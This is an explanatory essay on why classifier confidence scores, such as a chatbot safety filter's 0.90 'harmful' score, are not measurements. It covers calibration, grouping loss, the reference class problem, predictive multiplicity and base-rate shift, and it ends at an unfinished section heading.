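# How People Misread AI Confidence Scores as Measurements

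## What is a confidence score, and how does it differ from a measurement?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a machine-learning model assigns to one case or one output. Spam filters, fraud detectors, and models that screen chatbot conversations all produce such scores. The score comes from a formula that a developer fitted to past examples, and how reliable it is for one case depends on information the number doesn't include. People who act on a score often treat it like a thermometer reading, as a fact about the case that an instrument has established.

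Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a safety filter, a model that judges whether a prompt or a response breaks a content policy (research papers also call this a "guard model"). The filter gives a user's message a score of 0.90 for "harmful", and the message goes into a queue, where a reviewer has to block it, pass it to a specialist or let it go. The filter and the queue together form a monitor, an automated system that scores cases and passes some of them to people. The reviewer is an overseer, a person who decides what to do about the cases a monitor reports. The reviewer has only the text of the message and the score.

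### From the text to the number

The filter cuts the message into short pieces of text and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic combine these lists into one number, the raw output (or "logit"), which can be any size and can be negative. To train the filter, people label thousands of messages as harmful or harmless, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in that arithmetic so that the raw output rises for harmful messages and falls for harmless ones.

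A formula called the sigmoid then squeezes the raw output $z$ into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the raw output for the message is 2.2. Since $e^{-2.2}$ is about 0.11, the score is 1 divided by 1.11, or about 0.90. A raw output of 0 would give 0.50, and doubling 2.2 to 4.4 would give 0.99. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that one number is enough for two categories, since by convention it stands for the category numbered 1 and the other category gets the remainder. A score of 0.90 for "harmful" therefore means a score of 0.10 for "harmless".

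With more categories the developer uses the softmax, here in the form that *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) gives:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Each category $k$ has a raw output $z_k$, and $T$, the "temperature", is a positive number that the developer can set after training. Suppose "harmful" has the raw output 1.7 and "harmless" has −0.5, with $T = 1$. The exponentials are 5.47 and 0.61, and 5.47 divided by their sum is again 0.90. The same message would score 0.75 at $T = 2$ and 0.99 at $T = 0.5$. With two categories, changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the messages, so it has no effect on ranking ability, which is how well the scores put positive cases (here, harmful messages) above negative ones.

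The score also depends on the list of categories. If the developer had added a third category, "needs context", with a raw output of 1.0, the score for "harmful" would have been 0.62. The softmax divides a total of 1 among the available categories, even for a message unlike anything in the training data. *Softmax is not Enough* points out that such inputs can still get confident scores, and that adjusting the temperature does not fix this.

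Confidence scores are still not arbitrary, because training pushes them towards frequencies, at least the frequencies in the training data. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gave to the correct label. A score of 0.90 for "harmful" gives a penalty of 0.11 if people labelled the message harmful and 2.30 if they labelled it harmless. Over many similar messages, the average penalty is lowest when the score equals the share that people labelled harmful.

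Finally, the threshold is the score above which a system flags, blocks or escalates a case. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives 0.5 as a typical value and describes a model that gives every positive case a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, this model is right every time, so its 0.6 is a poor guide to how often it is right. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and if they had set it at 0.95, the reviewer would never have seen the message.

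### What a measurement needs

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the official dictionary of the science of measurement, defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference, usually a unit (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012, 3rd edition). To measure is to obtain by experiment values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. This implies comparing or counting, and it requires a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. The dictionary quotes an older guide, by which a measurement result is "complete only when accompanied by a statement of the uncertainty", but it allows a bare value where the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose.

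A measurement is a value obtained by comparing a property of a thing with a standard. It has a unit and a stated error, and repeating the procedure should give the same value.

These demands come from physics and chemistry, but social scientists, who have long studied properties that no instrument can measure directly, have equally strict rules. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies those rules to computer systems, starting with the example of a person's height. Each reading $\hat{h}_n$ is the true height plus an error, $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, and if the ruler has no bias, the average of many readings approaches $h$. Even here, someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count. And if the readings come from dating websites, where both sexes overstate their height and men do so more often and by more, averaging will not remove the error.

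Height is easy to measure because people can see it. Jacobs and Wallach call properties such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending "unobservable theoretical constructs", and harmfulness is another example. Nobody can observe these properties directly, so a model has to infer them from what people can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong.

### Holding the 0.90 to the standard

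The content policy defines the property "harmful" in more or less detail. JCGM notes that because any definition has finite detail, every measurement has a minimum uncertainty, however refined the measurement is. This minimum is negligible for the length of a steel rod, but it may be high for "content that could facilitate harm", since two careful reviewers can read the same clause and disagree.

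The quantity someone wants to measure can also differ from the one the instrument responds to. JCGM's entry on the measurand (the quantity intended to be measured) gives the example of a steel rod whose length is wanted at 20 °C when the room is at 23 °C. Physicists know how steel expands, so they can correct the reading. The filter was trained on labels, which record what some people called harmful on a particular day, and no formula can convert those judgments into a measurement of harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same gap in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest.

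Sometimes the difference between a score and a measurement is visible in the scores themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a test of Perspective, a comment-scoring service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, but only 3% when "a French man" replaced "a Black woman". The model was responding to something other than rudeness, and a reviewer who saw only the 32% could not have known that.

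It is unclear whether "harmful" is a quantity. Some properties have no magnitude, such as a country code or the colour of a spot test. JCGM calls these properties nominal, and its definition of measurement excludes them. If the policy only asks whether a message breaks a rule, yes or no, then the filter sorts messages without measuring anything. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) found no agreement among metrologists on whether "measurement" should cover nominal properties. In comments hosted by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) on the dictionary's next edition, one ISO commenter called qualitative measurement well established in chemistry and biology. The draft of that edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out for a vote in April 2026, keeps the old definition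 and puts nominal properties in a separate chapter under the name "examination".

Whether sorting is called "examination" or "measurement" matters less than it seems, because the draft's new chapter has entries for examination standards, calibration and uncertainty, so sorting must still meet those demands. The draft also counts a property as a quantity even if it can only be ranked, so the harmfulness of a message could be measured on an ordered scale. A filter trained on yes-or-no labels does not measure harmfulness in this way.

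Calibrating an instrument, in JCGM's sense, means comparing its readings with measurement standards whose values and uncertainties are known. In machine learning, calibration means agreement between scores and frequencies. The filter's closest equivalent to a reference weight is a set of test messages that people labelled, and those labels are judgements too.

Of the properties expected of a measurement, repeatability seems to be the one the filter meets best. JCGM requires the same procedure, system, operators, place and conditions, within a short time, and a filter with fixed settings will normally give the same text the same score twice. But repeatability alone doesn't make a score accurate, since a bathroom scale can read two kilos too high every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade text, separates random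 error, which shows up as inconsistent results, from systematic error, which repetition cannot reveal. Jacobs and Wallach also set a stricter test, that similar inputs should give similar outputs. In their example, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The equivalent test for the filter is to reword the message a few times without changing what it asks for and see how far the score moves from 0.90.

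A measurement can also come with a stated error. A carpenter's 90 cm might have an error of plus or minus 1 mm, and JCGM accepts such a half-width, with a stated coverage probability, as an expression of uncertainty. The 0.90 has no stated error. On the most favourable reading, the label "harmful" is the result and the 0.90 is its uncertainty. That reading needs evidence that messages with this score turn out harmful about as often as the number suggests, and nobody can show that from one message. Metrologists are moving towards the subject, and JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a workshop that stressed the relevance of uncertainty in AI classification.

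The missing unit is less of a problem than it looks. JCGM recognises quantities whose unit is simply the number one, such as a mass fraction or a count of molecules, and says they "convey more information than a number". A mass fraction of 0.90 means 90 grams of one thing in 100 grams of the whole. The filter's 0.90 comes without this explanation, so the reviewer has to supply what the 90 and the 100 refer to.

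### Five ways to read it

There are at least five answers in circulation, and each would need a different fact to make it true.

| Reading of the 0.90 | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The chance that the label is right | Of many messages with this score, about 90% break the policy |
| The severity of the content | Messages at 0.90 would do more harm than messages at 0.60 |
| The share of the content that is harmful | About 90% of the text breaks the policy |
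| The share of readers who would object | About 90 in 100 readers would call the message harmful |
| A sign that someone has already checked | A person or a second system compared the message with the policy |

Developers usually intend a confidence score to mean the chance that the label is right. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that calibration can be measured only over a dataset, so the score is a claim about a group of messages. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive in the population where the model is used. It is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. With the threshold at 0.5, precision is calculated over all flagged messages, whether they score 0.51 or 0.99, so a precision of 90% does not mean that 90% of the messages scoring exactly 0.90 are truly positive.

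Severity is how bad the harm would be, not how likely the case is to be harmful. A crude insult might score 0.98 because it is unmistakable, while a carefully worded question about growing a pathogen might score 0.30 even though it is more worrying. The way services present scores can lead people to confuse likelihood with severity. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* tells developers that a comment received "a score of 0.9 out of 1.0", which looks like a mark on an exam. But Perspective had a separate score for "severe toxicity", which suggests that the ordinary score was not meant to measure severity. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, a user of another company's toxicity models asked whether their scores were probabilities or the extent of something.

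The score does not measure what share of a message breaks the policy. If one sentence in a ten-sentence message asks for instructions to build a bomb, the whole message should score high.

It is reasonable to read a score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. The GitHub user quoted Perspective's documentation, by which a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. That is a proportion of readers, and one could check it by asking people. (Perspective API's front page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, speaks instead of the "perceived impact" of a text on a conversation, which a newcomer could easily take for severity.) The share of readers differs most clearly from the chance of a correct label in the middle of the scale. If readers split evenly over a joke, 0.5 is the right score and more information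 will not change it. But if 0.5 is the chance that a message breaks a definite rule, the score favors neither answer, and a closer look might settle the matter. Readers often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of the comments drew some form of disagreement from the people who rated them.

The last reading is that a high score means the answer has been checked. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, one of whom believed that a very confident system had already verified its answer. In the arithmetic above, the filter turned a text into 2.2 and 2.2 into 0.90 without looking anything up or asking anyone. The reviewer will be the first person to compare the message with the policy.

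## What does calibration tell you about a single case?

The reviewer can read 0.90 as "a 90% chance that this message breaks the policy" only if the filter is calibrated, and calibration has to hold at every score the filter gives. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition like this:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v \quad \text{for every score } v \text{ that the model gives}$$

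Here $x$ is a message, $p(x)$ is its score, and $y$ is 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The left side is the average of $y$ over all messages with score $v$, which is the share of those messages that are harmful. For a single message, that average is either 0 or 1, so it can't be 0.90.

Filters with several categories (violence, fraud, self-harm) need a stricter check than many papers apply. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that the common "top-label" test looks only at the score of the category the model chose. A filter can pass this test even if its self-harm scores of 0.10 are far too low, and a monitor with a low threshold for self-harm depends on those scores.

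### Expected calibration error

In practice few messages share exactly the same score, so developers sort them into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's average score with the share of its messages that are harmful. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard reading, adapted here to a harmful-or-harmless filter:

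$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share harmful}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins, and bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ messages. Suppose a developer tests the filter on 200 labelled messages. A hundred of them score 0.9, and 70 of those are harmful, so the gap is 0.20. The other hundred score 0.6, and 60 are harmful, so the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the messages, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

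Attaching that 0.10 to every score, like the carpenter's plus or minus 1 mm, would be a natural mistake. It would be wrong for all 200 messages, since half belong to a group whose score is off by 0.20 and half to a group whose score is exactly right. Guo and colleagues also report the largest gap in any bin (the maximum calibration error), which here is 0.20. The gaps are also uncertain. If the true rate in a bin is 70%, a sample of 100 messages could easily contain anywhere from 61 to 79 harmful ones.

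The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as *RCProb* (2026) warns. If 80 of the messages at 0.6 were harmful instead, the gap in each of the two bins would be 0.20, and so would the ECE. With one wide bin from 0.5 to 1, the average score and the share of harmful messages would both be 0.75. The ECE would then be zero, because the filter's overconfidence about one half of the messages would cancel out its underconfidence about the other half.

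Exact ECE, which doesn't use bins, also has a problem: it can jump after a tiny change in the scores. If a filter scores every message 0.5 and half of the messages are harmful, its ECE is zero. Raising the score of each harmful message by 0.00001 and lowering the others by the same amount increases the ECE to almost 0.5, because every message at the higher score is harmful and none at the lower score is. This happens even though the filter now ranks the messages perfectly. Gopalan and Hu describe newer measures that avoid such jumps, but they know of none that meets all four of their requirements.

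### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks on images and documents and found that most had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.53%. Guo and colleagues explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training penalty by pushing its scores closer to 1. In one training run, this reduced errors on new images from 29% to 27% but made the scores worse as probabilities.

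*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a paper on turning police reports of car crashes into probabilities, still describes modern neural classifiers as usually poorly calibrated. It concludes that developers have to measure calibration rather than assume it, and lists the older fixes, including Platt scaling, as the standard ones.

Platt scaling (after John Platt, who published it in 1999) leaves the trained model alone and adds a small formula at the end. The developer sets aside labelled messages that the filter did not train on and records the raw output $z$ for each. An algorithm then searches for two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that give the lowest average penalty on those messages when the new score is

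$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

From then on, the filter computes $z$ as before and reports $q$. Temperature scaling is the same procedure, except that the developer fits only one number, the temperature $T$ in the softmax formula. For two categories, the new score is $\sigma(z/T)$, so a temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5.

Applied to the original 200 messages, where the raw outputs are 2.20 and 0.41, the two methods give these results:

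| | Share harmful | Original score | Temperature scaling ($T$ = 2.44) | Platt scaling ($a$ = 0.25, $b$ = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 messages | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Other 100 messages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| ECE | | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0 |

Temperature scaling corrects the 0.90 but makes the 0.60 less accurate. Platt scaling has two parameters for two groups, so it fits both perfectly, but only on the messages used to set those parameters. Testing whether the correction works requires new messages, and on those the simpler method is often more accurate. On separate test images, the 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling cut it to 1.26%, while matrix scaling, a related but more flexible method with about ten thousand parameters, raised it to 25.49%.

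Both methods adjust only the raw output, so two messages with the same score before recalibration have the same score after it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which calibration got worse when the data shifted away from the training data. Guo and colleagues assume no such shift, but a change in the base rate alone can make the scores miscalibrated again.

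### What a calibrated score can hide

Suppose 5% of all messages to the chatbot are harmful. A filter that gives every message a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reviewer tell which messages are harmful. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives a similar example about weather. In a place where it rains every second day, one forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Another has a crystal ball, gives a chance of either 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated, so to tell them apart by calibration, someone has to check a subset of days, such as the odd-numbered ones, on which it always rains or never does.

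One version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, also distinguishes the two forecasters. The first gets 0.25 and the second gets 0. This score rewards a forecaster for using information as well as for matching frequencies, which is why *RCProb* treats such measures as a complement to ECE.

Real filters are more useful than the first forecaster, but they have a milder form of the same problem. A filter might give 100 messages a score of 0.8. Fifty are blunt requests for something the policy forbids, all harmful. The other 50 are scenes from crime fiction, and 30 of those contain usable instructions and break the policy. In total, 80 of the 100 messages are harmful, so the score is calibrated. Yet 0.8 is too low for every blunt request and too high for the fiction as a group.

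Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error the grouping loss, and they show how it fits into the total:

$$\text{total error} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The average squared error for the hundred messages is 0.16, which is the sum of three parts. The calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04, because the true rates, 1.0 and 0.6, are each 0.2 away from the score of 0.8. The remaining 0.12 comes from the fiction, where nobody who knows only the 60% rate can tell which thirty scenes are harmful. ECE measures only the calibration loss. Recalibration can't remove the grouping loss, because any formula based only on the score gives both kinds of message the same new score.

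To see how common this is in practice, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers. They took images with similar scores, had an algorithm split them into regions, and compared how often the model was right in each region. Most classifiers showed substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and origami versions of familiar objects, and recalibration did not reduce it. The researchers found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics it had not trained on and no sign of it on the five it had. The method gives only a lower bound, so finding no grouping loss is weaker evidence than finding some. Still, the results suggest that the problem is worst on unfamiliar material, which people trying to get past a safety filter have good reason to send.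 *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also found substantial grouping loss in the confidence scores of large language models.

Specialists overlook this too. Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected passages from well-regarded works that treat a calibrated score as the true probability for the individual case. For example, Kuhn and Johnson wrote in a 2013 textbook that well-calibrated probabilities "must effectively reflect the true likelihood of the event of interest". But a calibrated score of 0.8 reflects only the average likelihood across all cases that score 0.8.

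One response is to require calibration within subgroups as well as overall, which researchers call multicalibration. A multicalibrated filter's scores would have to be calibrated separately for fiction and for blunt requests, if its developer had listed those groups. Gopalan and Hu explain that the list depends on the available data and computing power. Their example is a disease predictor that is calibrated for the whole population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much. Multicalibration protects those patients if someone listed their history as a group. Its guarantee still applies to groups, though smaller ones, rather than to single cases.

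### Which group does the message belong to?

The "true rate" of 0.6 for crime fiction was itself a frequency in a group. If someone divided the fiction into published novels and stories that users made up on the spot, they might find rates of 0.2 and 0.9. A single message can belong to many groups, such as messages in English, about chemistry, from new accounts, or sent at night. Each group has its own share of harmful messages. These shares can all be correct, which leaves open which one is the probability for that message.

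Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid illustrates it with Sam, who wants to know their risk of dying within the next 12 months. A statistician could look up people of the same age and sex, then add smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. The answer changes with the choice of variables. Adding every known fact doesn't settle it, because the group of people who match Sam shrinks until only Sam is left, and then there is no frequency to look up. Dawid adds that a coin toss might become fully predictable to someone who knew enough about the thumb, the table and the air, and its probability would then be 0 or 1.

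Sometimes neither group is narrower than the other. Karl, one of Dawid's students, is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose he fails one exam in ten, and four in ten students fail the statistics exam. Both numbers are relevant to his risk of failing, but they differ. Combining them properly requires a model of how ability and difficulty interact, and people could reasonably choose different models.

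Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects not only the view that probabilities are frequencies but also versions of the main rival theories, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. Some versions seem to avoid it, but he calls those "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear what a probability is for. Devanesan makes a similar reply in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) to the suggestion that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about one patient. The doctor still has to decide which considerations should shape the belief, which was the original difficulty.

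Dawid gets further by holding the information fixed. He shows that if two forecasters use the same records, and both are calibrated on every subset of days that anyone could pick out from those records (every Tuesday after two wet days, for example), their forecasts must converge in the long run. So there is something close to a correct probability relative to a given body of information. On days when these two announce 40%, a third forecaster with better records might announce 10% or 70%, averaging 40%. The messages at 0.8 split in the same way, into 1.0 and 0.6, once someone knew which were fiction.

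The agreement holds only in the limit, so any finite number of forecasts could differ without breaking the rule, and no single day gets a definitive value. There is also no general method for producing such forecasts. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reaches a compatible conclusion about machine learning. When a system makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can shrink the reference class problem across all of them, but they can't solve it for one individual.

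### Equally good models, different scores

The reference class problem affects medical risk estimates. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes valid methods that give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors. Even models that learn from the same data and perform about equally well can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

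In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how often similarly accurate models give different predictions for the same person, using records of defendants whom COMPAS had scored. They fitted the most accurate simple model they could, then searched for others that were at most 1% less accurate. One of these changed the yes-or-no prediction for over 17% of the people, and 44% would have received a different prediction from at least one of them. The paper also proves that the share of cases where two equally accurate models give different predictions is at most twice their error rate, so two models that are each wrong in 10% of cases can differ on at most 20%.

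Two models can agree on every yes-or-no label and still give the same case very different scores. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, built two such models on artificial data, with almost the same error, ranking ability and expected calibration error (17% and 16%, so neither was well calibrated). For one case, the first model gave a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%. On real breast cancer data, 35.3% of the risk estimates could change by at least 20 percentage points without making the model noticeably worse.

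That last figure is a worst case, because Watson-Daniels and colleagues looked for the most extreme acceptable model separately for each patient. Switching to any one other model could move at most 3.6% of estimates that far. A hospital that replaced its model with a nearly equal one would therefore change few estimates by that much, though it couldn't know in advance which ones.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity filter 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the filter's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published filter. On 34% of the test texts, at least two of these versions disagreed about whether the text was toxic, including some texts on which all the human raters had agreed.

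Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, which seems too strong. The 34% includes every text on which even one of the 35 versions dissents, and adding versions can only raise the figure. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts. When versions disagreed, the typical split was 14% to 86%, or about 5 versions against 30, whereas a fair coin would split them about evenly. The test sets were also deliberately hard, and the published filter was right only 58% to 83% of the time on them. Marx and colleagues proved a limit on disagreement that is tighter for more accurate filters. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in medical models, where larger models were more accurate and disagreed less about individual patients. Even so, a user whose message falls in the 8.3% gets a different result because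 of a random number unrelated to the message.

### Does the score then measure nothing about the message?

Reading the filter's 0.90 as a measurement of this message is a mistake, in the strict sense of "measure". The score depends on which other messages score 0.90, on the information the filter uses and on the random seed, and nobody can compare it with a true value for this message. Dawid won't have his forecasts judged by how close they come to each individual's "objective" risk, because nobody knows those risks and because "there are no such things!"

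But a number can carry information about something without measuring it. The filter that scores every message 0.05 gives the reviewer no information about any particular message. A calibrated filter that scores some messages 0.90 and others 0.02 has used their text to sort them into groups with very different rates of harm, and knowing a message's group helps the reviewer judge it.

Dawid himself treats the number as odds for a bet. His example is Cain, a prisoner up for parole. Someone has to decide whether to release him, and being told "the risk does not exist" doesn't help. Dawid would consider everything he knows about Cain and about others, then state the odds at which he would bet on a violent act within 24 months. The parole board can check his past forecasts against what happened. If they have passed many such tests, on many kinds of subset, the board has some reason to rely on the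 new one, though nobody can ever verify it for Cain alone.

Gopalan and Hu show why such a bet needs a calibrated forecast. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is $p$, the average loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with the umbrella and $0.9p$ without it, so the best rule is to carry it whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to treat it as the true probability and apply this rule, and their average loss will be what the forecast implies. If the forecast is uncalibrated, the rule can lead to bad decisions.

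The same reasoning shows when grouping loss matters. Suppose that, for the hundred messages at 0.8, letting a harmful message through is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is then the better choice above a probability of 0.2. Both the blunt requests (1.0) and the fiction (0.6) are far above that, so a reviewer who could tell them apart would still block everything. Now suppose that a wrongful block is three times as bad as a missed harmful message, so blocking is better only above 0.75. A reviewer going by the score blocks all hundred messages, including 20 harmless ones, which is as bad as missing 60 harmful messages. A reviewer who recognised the fiction would let it through and miss 30. The score was calibrated in both situations, but in the second, relying on it alone did twice as much harm.

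The score is therefore the best basis for a bet only for someone who has nothing better, and the reviewer also has the message. Dawid advises using deeper information when it is available, but he also warns that judgement based on a mass of personal detail can be far from valid, however confident the professional. Reading the message gives the reviewer more information than the score alone, but experiments would have to test whether that leads to better decisions. Disagreement among equally good models is another reason for caution. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that people who know an estimate varies widely between such models could decline to use it or pass the case to an expert.

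### Calibrated and interpretable are different things

Calibration is a relation between scores and outcomes. It does not by itself make a score interpretable in the sense that matters to an overseer, which is that the person reading the score understands what it means. Researchers often present calibration as if it did. *h-calibration* (2025) credits it with providing "meaningful and interpretable predicted probabilities", and Guo and colleagues list interpretability among the reasons to want it, on the ground that people have a natural intuition for probabilities.

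A score can be calibrated without being interpretable. The filter's 0.90 could match the frequencies exactly while the reviewer mistakes it for the severity of the message, and further calibration would not correct that. A score can also be easy to understand but poorly calibrated. Most people can follow the sentence "Of 100 messages like this one, about 90 break the policy," but it is false for the hundred messages that scored 0.9 in the first example, because only 70 of them broke the policy.

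Fixing one of these faults can make the other more harmful. If the developer applies Platt scaling, those messages will score 0.70 instead of 0.90. This will help reviewers who understand the score make better decisions, but a reviewer who reads it as severity will conclude that the messages have become less dangerous and may move them down the queue, although their text hasn't changed.

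## Why can a score of 0.9 be wrong most of the time in use?

Developers often test a filter on messages in which harm is far more common than in real traffic, because a random sample would contain too few harmful messages to learn much from. Suppose half of the test messages are harmful and, for simplicity, the filter gives only two scores. It gives 0.90 to 90% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones, and 0.10 to the rest. Of the test messages that score 0.90, 90% are harmful, so the filter is calibrated on the test set.

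The company then runs the filter on its chatbot, where 1% of messages are harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, 90 of the 100 harmful ones score 0.90, and so do 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens every message that scores 0.90 will find that 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%, break the policy. The filter works as it did in testing, but harmless messages now outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the small share of them that score 0.90 makes up most of what the reviewer opens.

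The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds that a random message was harmful were 1 to 1 in testing and are 1 to 99 in use, so the odds behind every score shrink by a factor of 99. Nine divided by 99 is 1 to 11, which is a chance of 1 in 12. For a filter calibrated on half-harmful data, a score corresponds to these chances at different base rates:

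| Score | 50% of messages harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A score of 0.90 is still useful at a base rate of 1%. Only about 0.1% of the messages that score 0.10 break the policy, and a message that scores 0.90 is roughly 75 times as likely to break it. The reviewer's only mistake is expecting nine out of ten messages with that score to break the policy.

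### Correcting for a changed base rate

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a general correction. Their example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease, and so produces a model whose scores are wrong for the general population. For two categories, the corrected score $q$ is

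$$q = \frac{\dfrac{b'}{b}\,s}{\dfrac{b'}{b}\,s + \dfrac{1-b'}{1-b}\,(1-s)}$$

where $s$ is the original score, $b$ is the base rate in the data behind the scores and $b'$ is the base rate in use. Here $b'/b$ is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which turns 0.90 into 0.018. The other ratio is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which turns 0.10 into 0.198. Dividing 0.018 by the sum of the two gives 0.083.

Correcting the filter's raw output means subtracting the logarithm of 99, or about 4.6, so a raw output of 2.2 becomes −2.4. Every message's output falls by the same amount, so the filter still ranks messages in the same order. But if the company wants to block messages that are more likely than not to be harmful, it has to raise its threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.99.

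A better model would still need a correction when the base rate changes. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with the best possible classifier for its test data.

The formula needs both base rates, and a company that buys a filter may know neither. It also needs scores that were already calibrated. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that the correction works very well after suitable recalibration. The most demanding assumption is that only the proportions of harmful and harmless messages have changed, which researchers call "label shift". Messages of each kind must still look like those of the same kind in the test set.

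### When the inputs or the model change

That assumption can easily fail in real traffic. If a new school term brings chemistry students to the chatbot, 20% of harmless messages might score 0.90 instead of 10%. The queue would then hold 90 harmful messages and 1,980 harmless ones, so the chance that a message scoring 0.90 is harmful would fall from 8% to 4%. It would also fall to 4% if people learned to reword harmful requests so that only 45 of the 100 scored 0.90. The base rate is still 1% in both cases, so a reviewer who had corrected for it would still expect 8%.

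In face recognition, for example, software compares a photo of an unknown person (the probe) with a collection of known faces (the gallery) and gives each comparison a similarity score. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) used clear photos to set a threshold for deciding whether the person was in the gallery. They then blurred the probes or lowered their resolution. As quality fell, the share of people in the gallery who were correctly classified as present dropped below 2%. The threshold still rejected nearly everyone who was absent, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would have thought it was working well.

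Replacing the model can change the meaning of a score even when the inputs stay the same. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from many companies, and its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) warns that scores are not comparable across algorithms. Typical scores for a wrong face were around 0.5 with one company's algorithm and in the thousands with another's. Even with two algorithms from the same developer, 3DiVi, a score of 3.2 was above the typical range for wrong faces in one and well within it in the other. Such a change is harder to notice in a safety filter, because its scores always run from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.9 looks the same after an update that shifts them.

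### What the overseers never see

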